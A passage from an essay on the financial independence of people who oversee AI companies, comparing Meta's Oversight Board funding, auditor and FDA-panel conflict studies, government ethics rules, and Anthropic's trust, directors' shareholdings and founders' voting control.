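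The members are well protected. They serve three-year terms, up to nine years in total, and renewal is automatic for those who have fulfilled their contracts. This should remove most of the pressure that renewable terms create. Only the trustees can remove a member early, and only for breaking the code of conduct, never for a decision about content. Facebook (2019) gave the trustees this power after people it consulted worried about the company having it.

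Meta has much more power over the trustees. It appoints them, and the trust agreement, published with the Oversight Board Trust's *Deed of Amendment* (2023), lets it tell any of them to resign around the end of each term, with or without cause. It can also remove a trustee if anyone files a formal complaint with law enforcement accusing the trustee of serious misconduct, even before any charge.

The agreement protects trustees in other ways. It fixes their fee at $200,000 a year, adjusted for inflation, so they don't have to negotiate with Meta. It also covers their legal costs after they leave, unless a court finds clear and convincing evidence of bad faith or reckless indifference. But a trustee told by Meta to resign loses a further three-year term and at least $600,000 in fees.

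This weakens the members' protection too, because the trustees confirm new members, help to approve the Board's budget and ask Meta for more money. Meta doesn't have to agree. Since 2019 it has topped up the trust three times:

| Announced | Amount | Period it was meant to cover |
|---|---|---|
| December 2019 | $130 million | About six years |
| July 2022 | $150 million | Three years |
| 2024 | $30 million, or at least $30 million a year | Through 2027 |
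| May 2026 | $13 million | Through 2028 |

When the Oversight Board announced the $150 million, the trust's chair called it a vote of confidence in the Board's work. Accounts of the 2024 funding differ. The Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report* (2026) describes a single contribution of $30 million, while CNA's *Meta commits $13 million in additional funding for oversight board until 2028* describes at least $30 million a year for three years. Even the larger figure may be well below the $50 million a year Meta committed in 2022.

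The Oversight Board had about 80 full-time staff in 2022. In 2024, Social Media Today reported that funding cuts would reduce the Board's staff and its capacity to hear cases. The Board said its savings were targeted cuts that let it concentrate on its most useful work. It received 558,235 appeals that year, a third more than in 2023.

In April 2026, Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board* reported that Meta had told members it might stop funding the Board after 2028. According to Platformer's unnamed sources, Meta had already cut funding significantly that year and signaled further cuts in 2027 and 2028. Staff were expecting layoffs, and Meta was sending the Board fewer cases. One option was for the trust to create a new body that would do similar work for other platforms.

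The following month Meta committed the $13 million, so at the end of 2026 the Board has about two years of promised funding left. Paolo Carozza, a co-chair of the Board, wrote in *Meta Reaffirms Commitment To Oversight Board With Additional Funding* that Meta would also keep referring difficult cases.

### Did advance funding prevent dependence?

Advance funding seems to have only delayed the Board's dependence on Meta, but the delay was useful, and the Board's members don't seem afraid of offending the company. In April 2025, with funding in place through 2027, the Board criticized Meta for "hastily" ending its US fact-checking program. In October 2026, five months after the latest top-up, the Oversight Board (2026) complained of "recurring enforcement failures" around elections, including the removal of a protest movement's Instagram account and restrictions on the advertising accounts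 of Brazil's president.

However, outsiders can't see any criticism that the Board decided not to publish. A critical statement also does Meta very little harm compared with delaying a frontier model. Meta's tolerance of the Board is therefore weak evidence that an AI company would tolerate a safety committee that used its powers.

Paying in advance also left the co-chairs with more reason to worry about funding than ordinary members. One member's vote is unlikely to determine whether Meta funds the Board after 2028, so ordinary members gain little by being lenient. The co-chairs, however, are responsible for the whole institution, and under a recent change to the Board's structure they also help set its budget. This lets them protect the work they consider most important, but it means that some of the people who judge Meta's decisions also have to plan around its next payment.

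The trust agreement stops Meta from taking back money it has already transferred, but doesn't protect money it has yet to transfer. A likely explanation for the reported cuts in 2026 is that Meta had promised some of the money but not yet paid it.

There is no evidence that Meta was punishing the Board. Platformer linked the possible end of funding to the cost of AI infrastructure and a shift toward automated moderation. But a funding cut leaves a board equally short of staff whether the company is punishing criticism or has other priorities. If Meta had been required to keep six years of funding in the trust at all times, the Board would have had enough in 2026 to last until about 2032.

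Meta could also bypass the Board without cutting its funding. In May 2022, it withdrew a request for the Board's guidance on content about Russia's war in Ukraine, according to Axios' *Meta provides another $150 million in funding for its Oversight Board* (2022). In January 2025, Meta announced the end of its fact-checking program without consulting the Board. Engadget's *Civil society groups urge Meta’s Oversight Board to resign in protest* reports that a coalition with more than 250 members then urged the Board to resign as a group, arguing that it had no real power. A safety committee with a generous trust fund would be in the same position if management could release models without showing them to the committee.

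### The trial of pollution auditors in Gujarat

A randomized trial in the Indian state of Gujarat provides better evidence that changing how overseers are chosen and paid can make them more honest. Industrial plants there had to choose and pay private auditors to measure their pollution, so an auditor who reported high readings risked losing a client.

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports a two-year test of a different system, run with the state's pollution regulator. The researchers randomly divided 473 plants into two groups. One group kept the ordinary system. For the other, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, and sent engineers to recheck some of the readings. In the second year, they added a bonus for accuracy.

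Under the ordinary system, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particulates in smoke, but the researchers' own measurements showed that 59% did. Suspiciously many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and were more honest under the new one, so the improvement didn't come only from using better auditors.

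The plants also polluted less, presumably because they could no longer count on a false report. Pollution fell by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical spread between plants, and the worst polluters accounted for most of the drop.

The experiment doesn't show that the central pool alone made auditors more honest, because the researchers changed several things at once. Auditors in the new system also knew that no plant had chosen them and that an engineer might recheck their work. Their fixed fee was high enough to cover a proper audit, which ordinary fees often weren't. Any of these changes could have made them more honest, and the rechecks may have mattered at least as much as the source of the money.

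An AI company would therefore do better to copy the whole system, not just the central pool. It could let an outside body assign safety testers at random from an approved list, and have a second team repeat one test in five. Doing the same for committee members would be harder, because few people are qualified and nobody can recheck a judgment about acceptable risk the way an engineer can recheck a chimney.

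### Levies and public funding

A government could create a permanent central pool by charging every frontier AI developer a levy, which a company would have to pay even if it disliked its overseers' decisions. If companies with combined revenue of $200 billion each paid 0.02% of their revenue, the pool would receive $40 million a year, enough for 16 committees like the one in the example.

The US already funds the oversight of financial auditors through a compulsory fee. An earlier oversight board relied on money from the accounting profession, whose representatives refused in 2000 to pay for special reviews of whether the big firms were following independence rules. In 2002, Congress replaced this arrangement with the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which charges the fee to listed companies and brokers.

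A levy makes overseers less dependent on any one company but more dependent on politicians. The accounting board needs the SEC's approval for its budget, and in 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished the board, though that provision didn't become law. An industry can also bargain over a levy. Drug companies pay fees that fund much of the Food and Drug Administration's work on new medicines, and every five years, before Congress renews the fees, the agency negotiates its performance goals with the companies.

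Governments could instead pay overseers out of general taxes. Schuett and colleagues didn't think state funding was plausible for an AI ethics board, which leaves companies and philanthropists. That seems right for a board a company sets up voluntarily, since taxpayers have little reason to fund one that management can close. Public funding would make more sense if the law required the board and gave it real powers. Even then, a government that wanted to stay ahead of a rival country might be as impatient for the next model as the company. Philanthropists can lose interest, and some have investments in AI.

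A levy would work better for outside panels and safety auditors than for directors, because directors owe legal duties to the company, which normally pays them. A company could still ask an outside body to set the fees of directors who serve on its safety committee.

### When a secure overseer does the job badly

The rules that protect an honest dissenter also protect a member who is lazy or incompetent. If one of the four members stops reading the test reports two years into a six-year term, the company will pay another $400,000 for almost nothing. The damage to the committee is worse, because that member's vote still counts as much as everyone else's.

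The Oversight Board deals with laziness by paying members quarterly, after its staff certify that the members did the work in their contracts. The staff do this under the direction of a committee of members, so Meta has no part in it. A safety committee could do the same, and could also treat repeated failure to read the papers or attend reviews as grounds for removal.

Poor judgment is harder to deal with. A member may attend every meeting and still not understand the tests, or may vote to delay every model whatever the results. Management will also be most inclined to think a member incompetent just after that member has delayed a release. A safer rule would require a vote of the other members and the agreement of an outside arbitrator to remove a member for poor performance, and would forbid such removals while the committee is reviewing a model.

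A shorter single term would also limit the damage from a bad appointment. Four years seems a reasonable compromise, since it gives members time to learn the job and outlast most disputes with management. Six years would give a good overseer more security, but a company that had been stuck with a bad one for that long would probably insist on an easier way to remove the next.

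## Investments, employers and future jobs: limiting other financial ties

A fixed cash fee and a secure term remove most of management's power over an overseer's pay, but they don't affect what the overseer already owns or hopes to earn later.

Suppose a committee member earns a guaranteed $100,000 a year in cash. The member also holds $400,000 of the company's shares from an earlier job, and has $5 million in a venture fund that keeps a tenth of its money in the company. If delaying a model would cut the company's value by 15%, voting for the delay would cost the member:

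*($400,000 + $500,000) × 15% = $135,000*

That is more than a year's fee, even though the company gave the member no shares for serving on the committee. Overseers can also buy shares with their own money, as directors of Anthropic have.

Other financial ties are harder to value. An overseer's employer may sell computing power to the AI company or buy its models, as with the two OpenAI directors whose companies are large customers. Shares in a supplier give an overseer much the same incentive as shares in the company itself, because more models mean more orders for chips. Shares in a rival create the opposite incentive, since the rival may gain from a delay. Management could then dismiss a justified delay as self-interested.

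### Evidence that outside ties matter

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks panels of outside experts whether it should approve new drugs, and many of these experts have ties to drug companies. *Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (2014) examined 15,739 votes by 1,379 panel members between 1997 and 2011. Members with financial ties only to the company seeking approval had about 1.5 times the odds of voting in its favor as members with no ties. Members who sat on advisory boards for that company alone had about five times the odds. If members with no ties voted for the company 60% of the time, members with ties only to that company would do so 69% of the time, and those who sat only on its advisory boards 88% of the time.

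Members with ties to both the company and its competitors showed no significant bias. This finding may not justify letting AI overseers own shares in several labs, because some safety decisions affect all the labs alike. An overseer with shares in every lab would lose money by publicizing a danger common to all their models.

*Conflicts of Interest on FDA's Advisory Committees Don't Matter Much, Paper Finds* (Gaffney, 2015) reported on research that found conflicts had little practical effect on the panels' decisions. Both findings could be right. The panels in the 2014 study cast about 13 votes on each question, so one biased member would seldom change the result, but could easily do so on a committee of four.

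A company can also benefit an overseer by donating to their university or charity. *Granting Favors* (Ofer, 2025) studied 300 large US companies whose donations were visible between 2014 and 2019. Half of them gave to nonprofits affiliated with their own directors. Grants linked to each director involved averaged $715,000 a year, about two and a half times an average director's pay. In roughly half the cases, the company started giving only after the director had connected the two organizations.

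Cai, Xu and Yang (2020), in *Paying by Donating*, found that chief executives earned 9.4% more at companies that gave to independent directors' charities. An earlier draft, *Affiliated Corporate Donations and Director Independence* (2016), found poorer financial reporting only where the company gave to charities linked to the audit committee's chair or to several of the committee's members. Companies with weak boards may simply be more likely to make these donations and also to pay executives more or report poorly, but the link to particular committees makes this explanation less convincing.

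The NYSE's limits on business payments don't cover such gifts, so a safety committee needs its own rule. Ofer suggests that exchanges add up all the gifts linked to a director, so that a company can't split a large donation among several nonprofits. For a professor, the rule should at least cover the laboratory and department. Banning gifts to the whole university would be safer, but colleagues would lose their grants and the university might be reluctant to let the professor serve.

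### Disclosure

Disclosure is the least burdensome tool. It prevents secret ties and deters hardly anyone from serving except people who value their privacy, but it leaves conflicts of interest in place. Members of the US Congress must disclose their investments, but they may legally own shares in companies they oversee. The Nation's *How Congress Is Cashing In on the AI Boom* counted at least 106 members whose households had AI investments, including at least 44 on committees that handle relevant legislation.

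Disclosure forms can also miss indirect ties. Kanter and Mankowitz (2026), in *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives*, studied the lay members of FDA panels, who seldom take money directly from drug companies. At 38% of meetings between 2013 and 2022, at least one lay member was active in an advocacy group partly funded by drug companies. At 11% of meetings, the donors included the company whose drug was under review, and the members often did not disclose this at the meeting. The relevant section of the FDA's form is vaguely titled "Other Involvements" and takes up about 2% of the form. A safety committee's form should ask directly who funds the overseer's employer, laboratory and charities.

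### Recusal on a committee of four

Recusal works well for a narrow conflict, such as a contract with an overseer's employer. It also allows people who would refuse to sell their shares to serve. A member can weaken it by taking a narrow view of what counts as a conflict, or by discussing a model with colleagues for weeks and leaving only for the vote.

Recusal works badly when a member's conflict covers the committee's main job. A member with a large shareholding has little at stake in a minor update but a lot in the release of the company's most important model.

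If two of four members must recuse themselves from every major release decision, the other two have to make the committee's largest decisions, and they may be too few to hold a valid meeting. The Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law* normally requires a majority of a board committee's members to be present, which here means three. A company can lower this requirement in advance to as little as a third, which would make two enough. Both would still have to agree, because a decision needs a majority of those present. If the committee must vote to halt a release, one lenient member could then allow it to go ahead.

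Suppose that each of the four members would have a 70% chance of voting to halt a dangerous model if they had no conflict of interest, and that each decides independently of the others. The table compares three versions of the committee.

| Who votes | Votes needed | Chance of halting the model |
|---|---|---|
| Four members without conflicts | 3 | 65% |
| Two without conflicts, after two recusals | 2 | 49% |
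| All four, with two members' chances cut to 30% by their shares | 3 | 29% |

Recusal is therefore much better than letting the members with conflicts vote, but worse than appointing four people who don't have to leave. The two who leave may also be the ones who understand the models best, because many people get shares in AI labs by working there.

Delaware law lets a board name alternate committee members in advance. A company's bylaws can also let the remaining members, if they all agree, choose another director for the meeting. But the substitutes must be directors too, so at a company that pays its board in shares they will have a similar conflict. On Anthropic's two-member committee, a single recusal would leave one person to decide.

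The law won't require many of these recusals, because the Delaware Code's definition of a director's "material interest" in a transaction excludes benefits that stockholders share generally, such as a rise in the share price.

### Caps, blind trusts and forced sales

A cap on holdings keeps a conflict small enough that members don't have to recuse themselves. With a limit of $50,000 in any one AI company, a 15% fall in the share price would cost a member at most $7,500. Members can get around a cap by putting shares in a spouse's name, investing through a fund, or using derivatives (contracts whose value depends on something else, such as a share price). They can also exceed it by accident, since $40,000 of shares becomes $120,000 if the price triples. A cap mostly deters early employees of AI companies from serving, because they may own millions of dollars of shares.

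In a blind trust, an independent manager buys and sells investments without telling the owner what they are. Owners still know what they put in, so the trust becomes blind only as the manager replaces those investments. Shares in a private company may be impossible to sell for years, and until they are sold the owner knows the trust holds them. The fees also make blind trusts impractical for most people who aren't rich.

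Hiring an outside manager does not remove a conflict of interest if the owner can see the holdings. According to CBS News' *Trump owned millions in Nvidia stock as he pressed chip giant*, a White House spokesman said that independent managers run President Trump's portfolio without his input. But public filings show that the portfolio held between $13 million and $58 million of Nvidia shares at the end of 2025. In November 2026 Trump successfully pressed Nvidia's board to reinstate its chief executive, and the shares rose by more than 30%.

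Divestiture removes the conflict if the person really gives up the investment. Interior Secretary Doug Burgum, who is leading a White House effort to build AI infrastructure, agreed to resign his posts at an investment firm he co-founded but kept his financial interest in it. ProPublica's *Trump Official Who Wants Data Centers on Public Lands* cites an advocacy group's estimate that between $18.1 million and $64.4 million of his investments there are in AI companies. His department said he had met his ethics obligations.

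Forced sales are most likely to deter investors and founders. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who became Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, said he had sold hundreds of millions of dollars of investments "at a substantial cost to my net worth". He and his firm still kept more than 400 investments in technology companies with ties to AI, according to the NPR report *Trump tech adviser David Sacks under fire over vast AI investments* (KIOS, 2025). A letter published by the Senate Banking Committee cites reports that he was due to have a larger role until he declined to give up his firm.

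Tax adds to the cost. A researcher who sells $2 million of shares that originally cost almost nothing could owe more than $400,000 in federal tax. The company could pay the bill, but the overseer would then start work having received a large favor from it.

### Bans and waiting periods

An outright ban on owning shares stops overseers from buying them back later. To be effective, it should cover shares in rivals, suppliers and big customers as well as the company itself, and should apply to spouses and minor children. It needs an exception for diversified funds, because an ordinary pension that tracks the US stock market includes Nvidia, Microsoft and Alphabet. Banning outside jobs would remove conflicts of interest involving other employers, but it would leave a professor relying entirely on the committee's fee.

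An overseer with no investments in the company may still hope to work there. A researcher who expects to earn $1 million a year at the company has much more to gain from management's goodwill than from a $100,000 oversight fee. Requiring overseers to wait two years after leaving the committee before joining the company delays this reward. The company could get around the rule with a consulting contract or a research grant, so the rule should cover payments of any kind.

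Waiting periods mostly deter mid-career researchers, for whom two years is a long time to be away from the leading labs. They may also be hard to enforce, because California, where Anthropic and OpenAI have their headquarters, voids most contracts that stop people from taking a job. A company could instead commit not to hire or pay its former overseers for two years. Rivals could still hire them, but they have little reason to reward someone for being lenient with a competitor.

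### Two stricter public models

US officials face a stricter rule than company directors do. Section 208 of the U.S. Code's *Crimes and Criminal Procedure* makes it a crime for executive branch officials to take a substantial personal part in a particular matter in which they know they have a financial interest. Giving advice counts as taking part. The financial interests of an official's employer, and of anyone with whom the official is negotiating about a job, also count. If a safety committee adopted this rule, a professor could not review a model when the decision would affect their university's finances.

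According to a government explanation titled *18 U.S.C. § 208*, the rule applies only if the official's interest has a close causal link to the particular matter, so it may not cover a policy that helps a whole industry. Ethics lawyers told ProPublica that Burgum's investments appeared acceptable under the criminal rule, although separate ethics rules require officials to avoid even apparent conflicts. Prosecutions are rare, and TRAC's *Acts affecting a personal financial interest* shows two in its incomplete figures for fiscal 2026.

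The government can also waive the rule, as it did for Sacks. Kathleen Clark, a government ethics expert at Washington University in St. Louis, told NPR that his were "sham ethics waivers", while Sacks said the Office of Government Ethics had approved them. Waivers are useful when experts are scarce, but at an AI company someone outside management should grant them and publish the reasons.

The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, adopted a different kind of rule after a scandal in 2021. MNI reported that financial disclosures showed Robert Kaplan, who ran its Dallas branch, had traded millions of dollars of individual stocks in 2020, and Eric Rosengren of the Boston branch had traded securities tied to real estate. Both left, and the Federal Reserve announced new limits that October, according to Fortune (2021). The table compares the criminal rule with the Federal Reserve's *FOMC Policy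 on Investment and Trading for Committee Participants* (2022), which it reaffirmed in January 2026.

| | Criminal rule | Federal Reserve's trading rules |
|---|---|---|
| Main restriction | No part in matters that affect one's financial interests | No owning individual bonds, cryptocurrencies or derivatives; no buying individual shares or funds focused on one industry |
| Whose interests count | The official, spouse, minor children, business partners, employer and prospective employer | The official, spouse, minor children and trusts that the official or spouse controls |
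| Trading | No specific limits | 45 days' binding notice, prior approval, a one-year holding period, and blackouts around policy meetings and during market stress |
| Forced sales | None | Six months to sell forbidden assets |
| Waivers | If the interest is insubstantial, or an advisory committee's need for the person outweighs the conflict | In unusual and urgent circumstances, or for whole categories of assets |

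The Federal Reserve's approach suits a safety committee better in one respect, because members often know about bad test results before investors do. Members who must announce a sale 45 days ahead, and can't cancel it, will find it hard to profit from such news. A committee could also ban its members from trading from the day it receives a model's test results until the company announces its decision.

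But the central bank's rule only bans buying individual shares, so officials can usually keep those they already own. An AI company that copied this rule would let a researcher who became a member keep $2 million of shares from an old job. The company should instead require members to sell such shares within six months, and adopt the criminal rule's longer list of people and employers whose interests count as the member's own. The company can't prosecute anyone, but it can ask for brokerage statements, as the Federal Reserve (2024) decided to do, and treat a false disclosure as grounds for removal.

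### Friendship, gratitude and shared beliefs

Overseers may go easy on a chief executive simply because they like that person. Hwang and Kim (2009), in *It pays to have friends*, studied Fortune 100 companies from 1996 to 2005. They counted a director as socially tied to the chief executive if the pair shared at least two characteristics from a list that included military service, university, region of birth, academic discipline and industry. By the usual test, 87% of the boards had a majority of independent directors, but only 62% did when socially tied directors were not counted as independent.

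Boards that were socially independent as well as independent by the usual test paid their chief executives an average of $3.3 million less, when average pay was $12.8 million. Independence by the usual test alone made no significant difference to pay. Chief executives' pay and jobs also depended more on company performance when the board was socially independent.

These results don't prove that friendship caused the higher pay, and two people from the same region may never have met. But the usual test can miss many social ties. At the drug company Cardinal Health in 2000, ten of the 13 directors passed it, and only five of those ten also had no social ties to the chief executive. One of the ten came from the chief executive's hometown, had gone to the same university, and had given the chief executive's son a job.

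It would be hard to ban such ties on a safety committee, because a computer scientist who works in AI shares a discipline and an industry with many lab leaders. The scientist would fail Hwang and Kim's test even if they had never spoken to those leaders. Managers may also be quicker to tell a friendly overseer about a problem.

Gratitude for being appointed can also weaken an overseer's independence. Cai and colleagues cite research by Coles and co-authors which found that directors appointed during the current chief executive's tenure were weaker monitors. Having someone outside management choose the overseers should reduce this effect, though the overseers may then feel grateful to whoever chose them.

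Shared beliefs are even harder to regulate. An overseer who thinks that a careful company must stay ahead of careless rivals may approve a questionable release even with no money at stake. A company could reserve a seat for someone who doubts that it should be building such powerful models, but someone other than management would have to choose that person.

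## Anthropic: fixed fees for trustees, shares for directors

The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, who are outside management, choose most of the company's board. The trustees cannot own shares in the company, but the directors they elect can, and Anthropic pays those directors mostly in stock. If the board had to vote on delaying a model, the directors voting would have money at stake.

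### What the trustees earn

Each trustee earns $400,000 a year in cash, and the chair earns another $25,000, according to Financial Express's summary of the company's prospectus. The trust's rules forbid tying this pay to Anthropic's profits or to anything the company does, so trustees cannot be paid in shares or given a bonus for a successful product launch. They also may not buy Anthropic shares with their own money.

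Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that four of the trust's five seats were filled in late October 2026. The chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, a global health charity. Richard Fontaine runs a national security think tank, Ben Bernanke used to chair the Federal Reserve, and Christopher Stubbs is a physicist at Harvard. Bernanke joined in June and Stubbs in October, so half the trustees were new when the company listed its shares.

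A fee of $400,000 is twice what the trustees behind Meta's Oversight Board receive, so some of Anthropic's trustees could come to depend on it. Their terms last only one year, according to an Anthropic statement quoted by loops. This would be a serious weakness if management decided who stayed, but the trustees elect their own successors. When Anthropic announced an earlier trustee, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, it said existing trustees choose new ones "in consultation with Anthropic", so management can give its opinion but has no vote.

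A trustee who annoys the chief executive can keep their seat as long as the other trustees don't object. They might object if they think a difficult colleague is damaging the trust's relationship with the company. Because there are only four trustees, two or three people could end a colleague's $400,000 income within a year. A longer single term would remove this pressure with almost no downside.

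Financial Express reports the size of the fee but not who sets it. If Anthropic's board sets it, directors are deciding the pay of the people who can remove them, and a generous raise could look like a favor. If the trustees set their own fee, they have an incentive to overpay themselves. Either way, a published formula tied to inflation would leave less room for bargaining.

### Where the $8.4 million went

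Anthropic paid the trust $8.4 million in the first nine months of 2026. Trustees' fees can account for only a small part of this. Even with all five seats occupied the whole time, nine months of fees at the current rates would come to:

*(5 × $400,000 + $25,000) × ¾ = about $1.5 million*

That leaves almost $7 million, which Financial Express describes only as funding for the trust. It could have paid for staff, lawyers or outside experts, or the trust could be saving it for later years. Trustees with their own technical staff can check what management tells them before they choose or remove a director, and a reserve would let them keep working if Anthropic stopped paying. If most of the money went on legal fees for the stock market listing, the trust gained neither staff nor a reserve. A one-page breakdown of the trust's spending would therefore be useful to outsiders.

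### The chair's other job

The ban on owning shares leaves one large indirect tie. Shah will also be one of the first managers of the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund. The company has put 846.8 million of its own shares into the fund, worth about $70 billion at the $83 price at which it sold shares to the public in November.

Shah can't spend that money on himself. But a 10% fall in the share price would leave the fund with $7 billion less for its causes, and someone who has spent a career in global health might care about that more than a personal loss. The job could also become awkward if the fund considered a grant to the charity he runs. Anthropic could avoid both problems by having different people run the trust and the fund.

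### The directors' pay policy

Until September 2026, Anthropic had no formal pay policy for directors who weren't employees. The policy it then adopted gives them $100,000 a year in cash and, from the 2027 annual meeting, stock awards worth $325,000 a year. Committee chairs receive another $30,000 in cash.

A director's basic package is $425,000, the same as the standard packages at Alphabet and Meta. Shah earns the same amount for chairing the trust, but entirely in cash, while a director gets 76% of it in stock.

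| | Trustees | Directors who aren't employees |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly cash | $400,000 | $100,000 |
| Extra cash for a chair | $25,000 | $30,000 for chairing a committee |
| Yearly stock award | None | $325,000 |
| May own Anthropic shares | No | Yes |
| Vote on the company's decisions | No | Yes |

A director who kept four years of these awards would have $1.3 million of shares, assuming the price didn't change. A 10% fall in the share price would then cost the director $130,000, which is more than a year's cash fee.

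### Two men on the safety and risk committee

Vas Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, the two members of the board's safety and risk committee, both have a stake in Anthropic. Narasimhan, who runs Novartis, already has much more at stake than the pay policy alone would give him. He holds 176,050 Anthropic shares, so at the $83 offer price, a 10% fall would cost him:

*176,050 × $83 × 10% = about $1.46 million*

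He also chairs the compensation committee, so his cash fees under the new policy should be $130,000 a year. The loss would equal about 11 years of those fees.

Nearly all of this comes from an investment rather than from his pay. Financial Express reports that Bodhi LLC, which Narasimhan and his wife own, bought preferred shares in Anthropic for $9,999,614. Bodhi now holds 169,770 ordinary shares, so it paid about $58.90 for each. The other 6,280 shares in his total come from restricted stock units, and a 10% fall in the share price would reduce their value by only $52,000. If Anthropic had paid him entirely in cash, the same fall would still have reduced the value of Bodhi's shares by $1.4 million.

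He considered Anthropic a good enough investment to put $10 million into it, and a committee member with that much invested has a clear reason to hope that an ambiguous test result is harmless. The prospect of a 10% fall may matter less to him because the investment had already gained about $4 million at $83, so he would still be well ahead. The chief executive of one of the world's largest drug companies can also bear such a loss far more easily than an academic could.

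Liddell, a former chief financial officer of Microsoft and General Motors, has much less at stake. He holds 9,410 shares through restricted stock units, worth about $780,000 at the offer price, according to Financial Express. He and his wife also expressed interest in buying up to $3 million of shares in the offering through a trust. If they bought the full amount, a 10% fall in the share price would cost them about $378,000 on their combined holding, nearly four years of the basic cash fee.

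Neither man is a specialist in AI safety. Narasimhan may be the closer fit, because he is a doctor who led drug development at Novartis, and drug companies have to show regulators that a product is safe before selling it. He is also well placed to connect safety with executives' pay, since he sits on the committees responsible for each. But his time is limited, because he runs Novartis, chairs one Anthropic committee and is one of two members of another.

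### The rest of the board

The other directors have very different amounts at stake. The table uses the post-offering holdings reported by Financial Express and excludes any shares the directors may have bought in the offering.

| Director | Anthropic shares | Loss from a 10% fall at $83 |
|---|---|---|
| Yasmin Razavi | None in her own name | None directly |
| Chris Liddell | 9,410 | $78,000 |
| Reed Hastings | 9,410 | $78,000 |
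| Vas Narasimhan | 176,050 | $1.46 million |
| Dario Amodei | 237,259,602 | $1.97 billion |
| Daniela Amodei | 238,030,562 | $1.98 billion |

The figure of zero for Razavi is misleading because she is a partner at Spark Capital, a venture firm whose funds hold Anthropic shares, and partners in such firms usually receive part of the funds' profits. She formally disclaims ownership of the funds' holdings.

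Hastings, who co-founded Netflix, is Anthropic's lead independent director. A donor-advised fund that he set up expressed non-binding interest in buying up to $300 million of shares in the offering. A donor to such a fund gives the money away permanently but can still recommend how to invest it and which charities should receive it. If the fund bought the full amount, a 10% fall in the share price would leave $30 million less for charity, but Hastings himself would lose nothing. This threatens his independence less than a personal stake of the same size would, but he presumably cares how much the charities receive. A limit on directors' private holdings should therefore count donor-advised funds too.

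In early October 2026 one of the trust's four board seats was also empty, as it had been since Jay Kreps resigned in May. loops presumes that Kreps had a conflict of interest. The vacancy left three directors whom the trust had elected and three whom it hadn't. Under the charter in force before the listing, the chief executive could break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest in the vote, so Dario Amodei and two allies could have outvoted all the trust's directors. Filling the empty seat would probably increase the trust's influence more than any change to directors' pay.

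### The controlled company exemption

As a controlled company, Anthropic is exempt from some of Nasdaq's rules on independent directors, but it makes limited use of the exemption. Financial Express reports from the revised prospectus that a majority of Anthropic's directors are independent, as are all members of its audit and compensation committees. The exception is the nominating and corporate governance committee, which includes Daniela Amodei, the company's president.

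This has little effect on who joins the board, because the trustees choose their directors themselves. But nominating committees usually also recommend which directors should sit on which committees. If Anthropic's does, an executive with about $20 billion of shares helps decide who reviews the company's models. The company could easily prevent this by letting the trust's directors fill the safety and risk committee on their own.

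### A deliberate balance, or one step short?

There is a reasonable case for having trustees without shares elect directors who own them, because each group then has incentives that suit its job. Anthropic's directors have to look after shareholders as well as the public. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts the company's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, against about $131 billion of cash and short-term investments. A bad contract could ruin the company, so it's useful to have directors who would lose money if it did. The trustees have no such financial interest, and can remove a director who pays too much attention to the share price.

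The arrangement also helps with recruitment, since some experienced directors would turn down a board that forbade them to own shares.

The trustees, however, are one step away from the decision. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the prospectus gives them no authority over daily management or strategy. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026), a Wall Street Journal article published in German, describes the trust as opaque but able to stop company decisions. The two accounts may be compatible. According to loops, Anthropic must notify the trust before certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model, presumably so that the trust can act through its directors.

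Suppose the safety and risk committee is considering a model whose test results are worrying but unclear, and management wants to release it on Friday. The trustees can give advice or replace a director, but finding a successor takes time, as the seat that had been empty since May suggests. By the time a new director arrived, customers would have been using the model for months. The trustees' lack of a financial interest is therefore more useful for long-term choices, such as the makeup of the board, than for an urgent decision about a particular model.

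The case for a balance seems sound for most of the board. It is much weaker for the safety and risk committee, because its members don't need shares to motivate them to check contracts or acquisitions. Anthropic could pay the two members the same $425,000 entirely in cash, but that would make little difference for Narasimhan unless he also sold what Bodhi bought. Extending the trustees' ban on owning shares to this committee would cover both pay and private investments.

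The trustees might not have to wait for the company to do this. Since they choose the directors, they could require anyone they elect for safety work to agree to own no shares. Some candidates would refuse, and someone like Narasimhan might prefer to keep his investment and serve on the audit committee instead.

A more independent committee would still need expertise. The trust was supposed to combine expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise, but thezvi thinks it "continues to look like a good governance body, not an AI safety body." The four trustees' backgrounds support this view. People who have run charities or a central bank may be very good at judging a director's character but find it harder to tell whether that director understands the safety tests.

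### Who can overrule the trustees

The trust is also less secure than its power over the board suggests. thezvi reads the prospectus to mean that Anthropic's founders and employees can together overrule the trust.

The founders' power comes from a single special share, known as Class F, held by a company the seven of them own. The share carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, however many new shares Anthropic issues. Each founder has one vote on how to use it, and if no majority agrees, its votes follow those of the public shareholders. Each founder also has 1.6% of the total vote through ordinary shares, so all seven voting together would have about 61%. Employees have their own class of shares, which gives them votes only on certain matters, almost entirely in proportion to the number of shares they have pledged to charity.

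In 2023, Anthropic said that large enough majorities of stockholders could override the trustees and change the trust without their consent, because the trust was experimental. The required majorities would rise as the trust gained power, since the company expected to need fewer corrections as it learned from experience. In its 2026 filing, Anthropic defended the founders' control by calling them "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", The Straits Times reported.

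The case for some kind of override is strong because the trustees elect one another, and without one, nobody else could correct a few years of bad choices. Four or five people who answer to no voters or shareholders would then be choosing most of the board of one of the world's most valuable companies. The trustees could be too strict or too lenient, and if they were too lenient, the founders might overrule them to make the company more careful.

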